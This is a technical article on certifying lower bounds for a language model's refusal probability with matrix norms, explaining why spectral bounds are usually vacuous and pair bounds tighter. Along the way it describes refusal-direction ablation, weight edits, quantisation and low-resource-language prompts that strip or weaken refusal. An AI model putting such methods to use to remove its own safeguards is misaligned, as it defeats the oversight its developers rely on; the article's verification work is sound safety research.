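# Bounding Language-Model Logits and Refusal Probability with Norms, and Why the Worst-Case Bounds Are Usually Vacuous

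## What a worst-case bound on refusal claims

A large language model reads text and predicts what comes next. Companies that release one as a chat assistant usually train it further to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. A worst-case bound on refusal is a number p with a proof that the model refuses with probability at least p under every change to the model or its input within stated limits. People want such a bound because a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do.

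These bounds are usually built from matrix norms, which limit how much a matrix's output can change for a given change in its input. The resulting lower bounds on refusal probability are true, but for large models they are usually indistinguishable from zero. Whether a given bound is meaningful depends on exactly what it covers.

### From prompt to refusal probability

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A chat template adds marker tokens around the user's message, and the reply starts after the last of them. In a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chat models, each token becomes a vector of d numbers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, a small feed-forward network transforms each position on its own, and the model adds both results to the running vector (Arditi, Obeso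 et al., 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). After the last layer, the model rescales the vector. Qwen2.5-7B uses root-mean-square normalisation for this, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the same step when it reads token predictions out of that model. The final hidden state, h, is the rescaled vector at the position where the reply begins.

One large matrix W, the output head (also "unembedding" or "lm_head"), turns h into scores. It has one row per vocabulary token:

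z = Wh + b

Here b is a fixed vector of offsets, which many models leave out. Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, writes the same step with the matrix transposed, so that tokens are columns, and a reader who compares papers should check which convention applies. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

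p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Chat models open their refusals in very few ways, so Arditi and colleagues choose a set R of first tokens that count as opening a refusal for each model family. R contains one token for Llama-3, the "I" of "I cannot", and two for Qwen, which begin "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The refusal probability P_R is the total probability of the tokens in R at the first position of the reply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the same sum as a detector of toxic prompts that needs little compute. First-token refusal is only a proxy for whether the full response refuses. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the opening "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals found among 11,000 labelled replies of Llama-3.2-3B.

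Most of the mathematics runs on the refusal log-odds instead:

ℓ_R = log(P_R / (1 − P_R)) = log Σ_{t in R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t not in R} exp(z_t)

The log-odds ℓ_R is 0 when P_R is 0.5, about 4.6 when P_R is 0.99, and about 13.8 when P_R is 0.999999. The softmax denominator cancels in the log-odds, so limits on logit changes add and subtract on this scale. A log-odds bound B is a proven limit on how far ℓ_R can move. If ℓ_R starts at 10 and B is 3, it can't fall below 7.

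### Norms and Lipschitz constants

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A function has Lipschitz bound K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖ for all u and v

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that works, and any larger number is also a valid bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the constant for multiplication by a matrix W as the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. This norm equals the largest singular value of W.

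A toy model has two tokens, "I" (a refusal) and "Sure", a hidden state h of width 2, and no offsets. The rows of W are (2, 1) for "I" and (1, 2) for "Sure". When h = (1, 0), the logits are 2 and 1, so ℓ_R = 2 − 1 = 1 and P_R is about 0.73.

Shifting h by (0.1, 0.1), a vector of length 0.14, raises both logits by 0.3. The logit vector moves 0.42, three times as far as h. No shift is stretched by a larger factor, so ‖W‖₂ = 3. A shift by (−0.1, 0.1) has the same length but changes the logits by only −0.1 and 0.1, a factor of 1. This smaller change in the logits lowers ℓ_R to 0.8 and P_R to 0.69. In this example, the direction that W stretches most has no effect on refusal, because both logits rise by the same amount.

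You can't tell this from the spectral norm alone. The gap between two entries of a vector can change by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves, so the spectral norm gives B = √2 × 3 × 0.14 = 0.6, while the true worst case is 0.2. Comparing the rows gives the true value. A single logit is a dot product of h with one row, so its Lipschitz constant is the length of that row, which *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses across a whole vocabulary. Likewise, the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two logits is the distance between their rows. The row-difference bound D_R is the largest distance between the row of a refusal token and the row of any other token. In the toy model D_R is √2, which gives √2 × 0.14 = 0.2.

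### What may change

The perturbation set is the exact set of changes that a guarantee covers. A certificate is a proof that a property, such as P_R ≥ 0.5, holds for every change in that set. If the set is a ball, meaning all changes up to a given size, the certified radius is the largest size for which the certificate holds.

One way to change the hidden state is steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or removing a component from them. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, and removed that one direction at every layer. The 13 models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters, mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Unintended changes come from rounding in the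 arithmetic and from the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) lists compressing this cache as one of the things that can undo safety training.

Changes to the weights include fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes random noise and hardware faults. Weight changes can overlap with steering. Arditi and colleagues show that an edit to the weights can exactly reproduce their removal of the refusal direction. In Qwen 7B, that edit raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test set from 7.0% to 79.2%.

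Quantisation also shows the limits of bounding a change by its size alone. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, rounded the weights of three small chat models to 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B then complied with 34.8% of held-out jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. In a different test, where each reply began with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, an automated judge found harmful content in 24.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya then replaced the rounding error with shuffled or random errors of equal size, and the average effect was close to zero. Flipping the sign of the real error flipped the sign of the estimated effect. These errors all have the same norm, and a bound that depends only on the norm has to cover every error of that size, including errors far worse than any quantiser would produce.

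Changes to the prompt are the hardest to fit into a ball. Prompts are discrete, so swapping one token makes its vector jump. A translation changes nearly every token, so a small ball around an English prompt wouldn't contain its Twi translation. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested several 7–8 billion parameter models on harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In nearly every pairing of model and language, the prompts kept less than 10% of the refusal signal that English prompts produce. The study measured this signal in the models' hidden states, not in their replies.

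A changed prompt or a vector added at a middle layer affects h only through the layers in between. A proof has to bound how the change grows or shrinks through those layers, either by multiplying their Lipschitz bounds or by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer for all inputs in a region. CROWN is the best-known bound-propagation method.

### One prompt, a region, or every prompt

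Two guarantees with the same p can differ enormously in what they cover. The weakest covers one prompt exactly as it stands. For P_R, this needs no bound, because a single run of the model gives the value, up to rounding. The probability of a harmful reply is harder to calculate, even for one fixed prompt, because there are too many possible replies to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds this probability for one fixed prompt.

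A stronger, regional claim is that P_R(x′) ≥ p for every x′ within distance ε of a given input x. Most norm-based certificates have this form. They require the value of ℓ_R at x and a limit on how fast ℓ_R can fall. Even a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs does not guarantee refusal by itself, because it only limits how much ℓ_R can change from its value at x, and the model may already be complying there.

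A model should not refuse every prompt, because harmless requests deserve answers. The guarantee must therefore cover every harmful prompt, which requires a definition of "harmful" precise enough to use in a proof.

A certificate in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers every input x in a set S of m members, but only with a certain probability over a randomly drawn perturbation. It therefore holds for most perturbations, and an attacker, who doesn't draw at random, could pick a perturbation outside that majority.

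### Measured rates and certificates

Most published figures on refusal are averages. Arditi and colleagues report refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions from a test set called JailbreakBench, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that such metrics feed directly into model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. These averages depend on the choice of prompts, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that a more toxic set inflates the refusal rate by itself. They also depend on chance, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of them.

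If 100 sampled replies to one prompt are all harmless, the true probability of a harmful reply could still be as high as 1 − 0.005^(1/100), or about 5.2%, at 99% confidence. This bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard confidence interval that Nazeri and colleagues apply to this problem. Sampling more replies lowers the bound, but only for that prompt.

Rare failures matter in practice because a model can look safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion harmful requests would produce about a thousand failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds rare harmful outputs with far fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting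 the results, but this still produces an estimate. A certificate covers every input in the perturbation set, so a single counterexample would refute it, however good the average.

### Loose and vacuous bounds

A loose bound is true but far from the worst value that can occur. The toy model's B of 0.6 is three times the real worst case of 0.2, but it is still useful because it guarantees that ℓ_R stays at or above 0.4 and P_R above 0.59. The same method guarantees that refusal remains the likelier first token for any shift of h shorter than 0.24. The true limit is 0.71, so the loose bound certifies about a third of the real radius, which is more than enough if rounding errors never exceed 0.01.

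If shifts of length 10 are allowed, the spectral norm gives B = 42.4, and the guaranteed floor on P_R drops to about 10⁻¹⁸. The true minimum is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is too low by twelve orders of magnitude, but even at the true minimum the toy model would stop refusing.

A vacuous bound adds no information. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (2025) formally defines a lower bound as vacuous if it equals the smallest value the quantity could take. A lower bound of 0 or less on a probability is therefore vacuous. Bounding the probability directly in the toy model gives such a result. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has Lipschitz constant ½, so a shift of length 10 can change P_R by at most ½ × 3 × 10 = 15, which gives a lower bound of 0.73 − 15 = −14.27.

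The log-odds route cannot fail in that way, because every finite ℓ_R corresponds to a probability above zero. It fails instead by giving a bound that is practically vacuous, meaning positive but too small to be useful. For example, a model that exactly met a floor of 10⁻³⁰ would almost certainly not refuse once in a billion billion requests. There is no agreed threshold for "practically vacuous", so anyone who publishes a floor should report its value, not just that it is positive.

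Even small real networks reach these magnitudes. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) trained a transformer of 145 million parameters under constraints that guarantee a Lipschitz bound in advance. The version that matched an ordinary model's performance had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which guarantees that the output changes by less than one unit only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. A version with a bound of 10 reached 21.2% validation accuracy, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary model.

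## Computing the largest possible logit change at the output head

The output head is the easiest part of the model to bound because it is a single known matrix followed only by the softmax. Given its weights W and a limit on ‖Δh‖, the distance the final hidden state can move, we can calculate a limit on how far the logits can move. The limit on ‖Δh‖ depends on the earlier layers, and we assume it is known here.

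### Folding the gain into the head

RMSNorm divides the running vector x by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain:

h = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The split of scale between g and W is arbitrary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that you can scale up one coordinate's gain and scale down the matching column of W by the same factor without changing any logit. Doubling all the gains and halving W would halve ‖W‖₂ without changing the model's behaviour, so a spectral norm means little unless the gain is also given.

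To fix this, we fold the gain into W by multiplying each column by its gain, and let h be the vector before the gain is applied. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) does this for Pythia, Llama and Qwen models before computing any singular values. From here on, W and h refer to these folded versions. Code that reads the head's input usually returns the state after the gain, so a measured Δh has to be divided elementwise by g before it is used in the bounds.

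Folding also nearly fixes the length of h. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that without a gain, the output of RMSNorm is never longer than √d, and is exactly √d when ε is zero. All final hidden states therefore lie on or just inside a sphere of radius √d, and no two are more than 2√d apart. For d = 4096, the radius is 64 and the maximum distance is 128. Without folding, the limit on the length of h is √d times the largest gain, so a single gain of 10 would raise that limit from 64 to 640.

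Some papers, including *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), describe RMSNorm as placing the state on the unit sphere. This description is harmless when only directions matter. But in a bound that multiplies by ‖h‖, taking the length as 1 would make the result 64 times too small for d = 4096, so the certificate would be false.

Pythia models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset at the end. The length limit is the same, and the offset cancels when you subtract one state from another.

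### Three bounds

If the head stays fixed, the logits change by Δz = WΔh. Write w_i for row i of W. Three limits follow.

**The spectral bound** covers the whole logit vector:

‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖Δh‖₂

This bound follows from the definition of the spectral norm. Equality holds only when Δh points along the direction that W stretches most. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) proves the same upper bound for gradients backpropagated through the head, and shows that the actual amplification depends on how the gradient aligns with each singular direction.

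**The row bound** covers one logit:

|Δz_i| = |w_i · Δh| ≤ ‖w_i‖ ‖Δh‖

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, since a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. For a single logit, this bound is never looser than the spectral one. Row i equals Wᵀe_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so ‖w_i‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂.

**The pair bound** covers the gap between two logits:

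|Δ(z_i − z_j)| = |(w_i − w_j) · Δh| ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖Δh‖ ≤ √2 ‖W‖₂ ‖Δh‖

The middle step is Cauchy–Schwarz again. The last step holds because w_i − w_j = Wᵀ(e_i − e_j), and e_i − e_j has length √2.

You could also bound the gap by adding the row bounds of its two logits. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than the pair bound, and it can be larger than the spectral bound. In the toy model, the two row lengths add up to 4.47, compared with 4.24 for √2‖W‖₂ and 1.41 for the distance between the rows.

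The pair bound is exact if Δh can be any vector up to a given length, because a shift of that length along w_i − w_j reaches it. For real states the bound is slightly loose, because h + Δh must also lie on the sphere.

The row-difference bound D_R is the number to compute for refusal. With two refusal tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, this requires only about 304,000 distance calculations, whereas comparing every pair of tokens would require 11.5 billion.

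Many heads also contain padding rows that correspond to no real token. Xu found that these rows receive an average probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷ on ordinary text. Unless the software that runs the model blocks these rows, a certificate still has to include them, because a worst-case h need not resemble any that ordinary text produces.

### Why a common shift inflates the spectral norm

Adding the same vector c to every row of W changes every logit by the same amount, c·h. The probabilities stay the same for any h, because the factor exp(c·h) appears in every term of the softmax and cancels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked a more general version of this numerically with 1,000 random hidden states and 100 rewritten versions of a small ten-row head. The probabilities never differed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

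The pair bound ignores the shift too, since (w_i + c) − (w_j + c) = w_i − w_j. The spectral norm does not. Let μ be the average of the V rows and W̃ the centred head, in which every row has had μ subtracted. For any vector u,

‖Wu‖² = ‖W̃u‖² + V(μ·u)²

This follows from the Pythagorean theorem, because the entries of W̃u sum to zero, so W̃u is perpendicular to the part that is equal in every entry. Centring therefore never increases the spectral norm. No other common shift gives a smaller norm, because a different choice of c would add a vector with equal entries back to W̃u.

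The equation also shows how large the waste can be. If u points along μ, it gives ‖W‖₂ ≥ √V ‖μ‖. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 rows, so √V is about 358, and a mean row of length 0.1 would put the spectral norm above 35.

Real heads have such a shift. In Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found that by the end of training the mean row points almost exactly along the direction that the raw head stretches most. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) cites earlier work that traces the shift to the Adam optimiser. It proposes centring the rows after every training step, because a large common shift can make the logits big enough for rounding errors to destabilise training.

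Centring only partly tightens the bound, because the spectral norm still combines the logit changes of every token in the vocabulary. The d squared singular values of W̃ sum to the total squared length of its V rows, so the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm, is at least √(V/d) times the root-mean-square row length. For Llama-3.1-8B this factor is 5.6, and the spectral norm reaches this minimum only if W̃ stretches every direction equally.

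A large stretch is also an unreliable sign that a direction matters. Xu changed the final hidden state of ten models along the 5% of directions that the head stretches least. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. The head's rows for the two most likely tokens tend to differ along these directions.

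Gemma 2 needs separate treatment because it replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30) before the softmax, a step called soft-capping that Stollenwerk and colleagues describe. With soft-capping, a constant added to every raw logit no longer cancels in the softmax. Raw logits of 10 and 0 are 9.6 apart after capping, but if both rise by 30, the capped gap shrinks to 3.3. The pair bound can therefore fail for capped logits. The row and spectral bounds still hold if computed from the uncentred head, because capping never increases the change in a logit.

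Commercial services often return log-probabilities instead of logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that centring the log-probabilities gives the same vector as centring the logits. An outside tester can therefore still compare observed changes with a claimed bound.

### Singular values of real heads

Miyashita computed the singular values of three published heads, without folding in the gain or centring the rows. The first five columns below are Miyashita's figures, and the last column follows from them.

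| Model | V | d | Largest singular value | Second largest | Average row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 409.66 | 107.16 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 135.43 | 22.88 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 21.76 | 11.44 | 0.19 to 0.62 |

The upper bounds on the row lengths come from the singular values, whose squares sum to the total squared length of all rows. Miyashita reports the 20th singular value, and no later one can exceed it. The lower bounds come from a score that Miyashita uses to find rarely trained tokens. The score sums the absolute values of a row's components along all d singular directions. This sum is at most √d times the row's length, so the length is at least the score divided by √d.

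In all three models, the spectral norm is at least 35 times the average row length, and for Gemma it is at least 127 times. A short vector added to every row could account for most of this gap. Since ‖μ‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂/√V, Gemma's mean row has length at most 0.81, and a mean row of that length would be enough to produce the full spectral norm of 409.66.

Centring subtracts μ from every row of W. This is a rank-one change, so it cannot bring the spectral norm below W's second singular value. Centring would therefore leave Qwen's norm between 22.88 and 135.43, and GPT-OSS's between 11.44 and 21.76. It could reduce GPT-OSS's norm by a factor of at most 1.9.

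These values can't be used directly in a certificate because they don't include the gains. They also don't determine D_R, which depends on individual rows. They can change during training, so the norm has to be recomputed for each checkpoint. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that the singular values of small Pythia heads first became more even, then late in training abruptly became dominated by one value.

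### Computing the spectral norm by power iteration

Power iteration finds ‖W‖₂ without a full decomposition:

1. Pick a random vector u with d entries and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute y = Wu. Its length ‖y‖ is the current estimate of ‖W‖₂.
3. Compute Wᵀy, scale it to length 1, and use it as the new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops rising.

For the centred head, step 2 includes subtracting the mean of y from each of its entries, so there is no need to store W̃ separately.

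Each round multiplies the part of u along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so u gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest singular value. In the toy model, starting from u = (1, 0), the estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998, and the true norm is 3. The estimates converge faster when the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest is higher. Each round shrinks the second direction relative to the first by a factor of 35 with Qwen's raw head, but only 3.6 with GPT-OSS's. Centring lowered the ratio in the late checkpoints of all three models that He and colleagues examined, so the centred norm usually takes more rounds.

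Each power iteration estimate is the amount by which W stretches one particular vector, so the estimates approach ‖W‖₂ from below, but a certificate requires an upper bound. An estimate that has stopped rising might also have settled near the second singular value because the random start contained almost none of the first singular direction. Adding 1% for safety is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

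A proof needs an upper bound, and Xu's method is a good starting point. It builds the d × d matrix G = WᵀW in double precision, a block of rows at a time, and computes its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of W. The square root of the largest eigenvalue is ‖W‖₂, up to rounding.

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, also gives a guaranteed upper limit on ‖W‖₂. The trace of Gᵏ is the sum of all singular values of W raised to the power 2k, so it lies between ‖W‖₂²ᵏ and d‖W‖₂²ᵏ. Its 2k-th root therefore lies between ‖W‖₂ and d^(1/(2k))‖W‖₂. For d = 4096, squaring G ten times gives k = 1024, and the limit exceeds ‖W‖₂ by at most about 0.4%, plus a small allowance for rounding.

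The pair bound avoids this problem because D_R is the largest distance in a finite list, and the only error in each distance comes from rounding.

### When the head itself changes

Fine-tuning or quantisation can change W as well as h. If the new head is W + ΔW and the hidden state stays the same, the logits change by ΔW h, and

‖ΔW h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖h‖ ≤ √d ‖ΔW‖₂

If both change, the logits move by WΔh + ΔW(h + Δh). The new state h + Δh also has length at most √d, so the gap between two logits moves by at most

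‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖Δh‖ + √d ‖Δw_i − Δw_j‖

Small changes to the head's weights can change the logits a lot because they are multiplied by the full length of h. With d = 4096, if the difference between two rows changes by a vector of length 0.1, the gap between their logits can change by up to 6.4. ΔW also includes any change to the final gain, because the gain is folded into the head.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves W as it is and adds a product BA, where B has V rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small, often 8 or 16. Applying the definition of the spectral norm twice gives

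‖BAu‖ ≤ ‖B‖₂ ‖Au‖ ≤ ‖B‖₂ ‖A‖₂ ‖u‖

so ‖BA‖₂ ≤ ‖B‖₂‖A‖₂. If ‖B‖₂ = 0.5 and ‖A‖₂ = 0.4, the update has a norm of at most 0.2. With d = 4096, it can move the logit vector by at most 12.8 and any gap by at most 18.1.

This product is often too large, because A's output may have no component in the direction that B stretches most. If you have the actual matrices, you can get a tighter bound with little computation, because the squared non-zero singular values of BA are the non-zero eigenvalues of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), which is only 16 × 16 when r is 16. For a single gap, row i of the update is b_iA, where b_i is row i of B, so the distance to use is ‖(b_i − b_j)A‖. The final gain needs to be folded into A's columns, and the bound also needs to include the scaling factor that most LoRA software applies to BA.

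Some models use the same matrix for the head and the input embeddings. Kim analyses how a training signal at the output of such a model updates the shared matrix by two paths, one of which runs back through the whole network. Changing this matrix also changes the vectors that enter the first layer, so h changes too and Δh can't be set to zero.

Fine-tuning changes the head more in some models than in others. Miyashita compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the leading singular directions of Gemma-2-2B's head grouped the same tokens in both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that had grouped punctuation and brackets now grouped words from several languages. The comparison doesn't give ‖ΔW‖₂, which has to be computed from the difference between the two sets of weights.

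### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a particular model. Let d = 4096, so ‖h‖ = 64, and suppose the hidden state can move by 5% of its length, so ‖Δh‖ = 3.2. On the sphere, this move turns the hidden state by about three degrees. Let D_R = 1.5 and ‖W‖₂ = 50.

The pair bound limits the change in any gap between a refusal token and another token to

1.5 × 3.2 = 4.8 nats

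A nat is the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural. The spectral bound gives

√2 × 50 × 3.2 = 226 nats

Both statements are true of the same head and the same change. The spectral bound is 47 times as large because √2 × 50 is 47 times 1.5, and the ratio is the same for any ‖Δh‖. With 128,256 tokens, a mean row of length 0.14 could account for the whole norm of 50 without affecting any probability. If centring reduced the norm to 15, the spectral bound would still be 68 nats, or 14 times the pair bound.

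Suppose the refusal token "I" starts 10 nats ahead of every other token. For a 5% change in the hidden state, the pair bound guarantees that it stays at least 5.2 nats ahead, so it remains the most likely first token. The spectral bound allows it to fall 216 nats behind, a change of 226 nats, which no hidden state could produce. Two states are never more than 128 apart, so even if the earlier layers could move h anywhere on the sphere, no refusal gap could change by more than 1.5 × 128 = 192 nats.

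## Turning a logit bound into a bound on refusal probability

In the worked example, a 5% change in the final hidden state can move the gap between a refusal token and any other token by at most B = 4.8 nats. To guarantee a minimum refusal probability, we need to bound how far P_R can fall. One method multiplies the change by softmax's steepest slope and subtracts the result from P_R. Another subtracts B from the log-odds ℓ_R and converts the result back to a probability. Both lower bounds are valid, but the log-odds bound is always higher.

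### The additive conversion

A small increase in a logit z_i raises its probability p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other probability p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. These rates form a square matrix J, and the Lipschitz constant of softmax is the smallest upper bound on the norm of J across all logits. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that this constant is exactly ½ for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ordinary length (ℓ2), the sum of the absolute entries (ℓ1) and the largest absolute entry (ℓ∞).

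The proof starts with the absolute values in row i of J, which add up to

p_i(1 − p_i) + p_i(1 − p_i) = 2p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ ½

The ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum, and the ℓ1 norm is its largest absolute column sum. J is symmetric, so the two norms are equal, and both are at most ½. A standard inequality bounds every ℓp norm with 1 < p < ∞ by a weighted geometric mean of these two, so those norms are also at most ½.

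Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is safe but twice as large as necessary. Nair also corrects a 2022 claim that the constant is ¼, a value that would make a certificate false. The value ½ can't be lowered. Nair gives an example with ten logits, two at 0 and eight at −20, where a tiny shift in the logits moves the probabilities 0.49999995 times as far.

Real models come almost as close to ½. Nair added small random changes to the attention scores that two language models computed on prompts from PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The largest ratio for the softmax inside the attention layers was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. For the output logits of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the ratios stayed well below ½.

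For refusal we only need the change in one number, P_R. By the definition of log-odds, P_R = σ(ℓ_R), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of this curve is P_R(1 − P_R), which is largest at P_R = ½, where it equals ¼. If the log-odds can move by at most B, then

|ΔP_R| ≤ B/4

This ¼ is consistent with Nair's ½ because it multiplies the change in log-odds, which can be twice the largest change in any single logit. For example, if every refusal logit falls by 1 and every other logit rises by 1, the log-odds of refusal fall by 2.

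The additive bound is only useful for small B. It gives a floor of P_R − B/4, which is zero or less once B reaches 4P_R. Since P_R is at most 1, the bound is vacuous whenever B is 4 or more. In the worked example, B is 4.8, so the bound allows P_R to change by 1.2.

Chen and colleagues prove another additive bound, a lower bound on the probability that a model samples the same token from two different hidden states. The bound is Σ p_k² minus the length of the head's longest row times the distance between the states. The sum of squares is at most 1, so if the longest row has length 2, the bound falls to zero by the time the states are 0.5 apart. For d = 4096, that distance is less than 1% of the length of a hidden state. Their proof limits the change in the probability of any set of tokens to the largest logit change. This limit can be halved, because the set's log-odds change by at most twice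 the largest logit change, and a probability changes by at most ¼ as much as its log-odds.

### The log-odds conversion

The gradient of ℓ_R with respect to the hidden state is a difference of two weighted averages of rows of W:

∇ℓ_R = Σ_{i in R} (p_i / P_R) w_i − Σ_{j not in R} (p_j / (1 − P_R)) w_j

The weights in each sum are positive and add up to 1. The gradient is therefore also a weighted average of the differences w_i − w_j, where i is a refusal token and j is not. None of these differences is longer than D_R, so the gradient isn't either. If h moves in a straight line to h + Δh, the log-odds change by at most D_R per unit of distance:

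|Δℓ_R| ≤ D_R ‖Δh‖ = B

Some points on this line lie inside the sphere that contains the real hidden states. This doesn't affect the proof, because the limit on the gradient holds for every vector h. Since σ is an increasing function, the new refusal probability P_R′ satisfies

σ(ℓ_R − B) ≤ P_R′ ≤ σ(ℓ_R + B)

The same interval can be derived without calculus. If no gap z_i − z_j between a refusal token and a non-refusal token changes by more than B, every ratio exp(z_i)/exp(z_j) changes by a factor of at most e^B, so the odds of refusal also change by a factor of at most e^B. Any valid limit on these gaps can be used as B, including the previous section's limit for a head whose weights change. In Gemma 2, soft-capping invalidates the pair bound, but B can be the sum of the row bounds for the two tokens.

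The following table gives the guaranteed minimum when P_R starts at 0.99, so that ℓ_R = 4.6.

| B (nats) | Minimum P_R, log-odds conversion | Minimum P_R, additive conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 4.8 | 0.45 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | −1.51 |
| 226 | about 10⁻⁹⁶ | −55.5 |

In the worked example, the minimum refusal probability is 0.45 under the pair bound of 4.8 nats and practically zero under the spectral bound of 226 nats.

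The floor falls slowly while B is well below ℓ_R. Once B is well above ℓ_R, each additional 2.3 nats divides the floor by ten. Doubling B can therefore make a useful certificate useless, as when going from 5 to 10 nats lowers the floor from 0.40 to 0.0045.

The floor can also be lower than the true worst case, because D_R may come from a rare token whose row is far from the refusal rows, while the tokens that compete with refusal have much closer rows.

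### The radius that keeps refusal likely

P_R stays above one half as long as B < ℓ_R, which gives a certified radius of

‖Δh‖ < ℓ_R / D_R

With ℓ_R = 4.6 and D_R = 1.5, the radius is 3.1, or 4.8% of the length of a hidden state when d = 4096. The radius that keeps P_R at or above a stricter threshold p is (ℓ_R − log(p/(1 − p)))/D_R, which is 1.6 for p = 0.9.

The radius grows with the logarithm of the odds, so each additional 9 in P_R adds about 2.3/D_R to the radius. A model that starts at P_R = 0.999999 has a radius of 9.2 in this example, about three times what it is at 0.99.

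Software should compute the log-odds ℓ_R directly from the logits, because large values of ℓ_R matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so software that computes ℓ_R from P_R can't return a finite value above 16.6. If P_R rounds to 1, the software returns an infinite ℓ_R and falsely certifies an infinite radius.

### A floor that holds for every prompt

Gemma 2's soft-capping keeps every final logit between −30 and 30, and its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. A token is least likely when its own logit is near −30 and all the others are near 30, so its probability is always at least

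e⁻³⁰ / (e⁻³⁰ + 255,999 e³⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

This bound holds for every prompt, hidden state and change to the weights, as long as the cap stays in place. It provides no information about refusal, because it also holds for an untrained model with the same cap and vocabulary, and for a model fine-tuned never to refuse. A developer could still truthfully claim that the model has a proven, positive probability of opening with a refusal token on any prompt.

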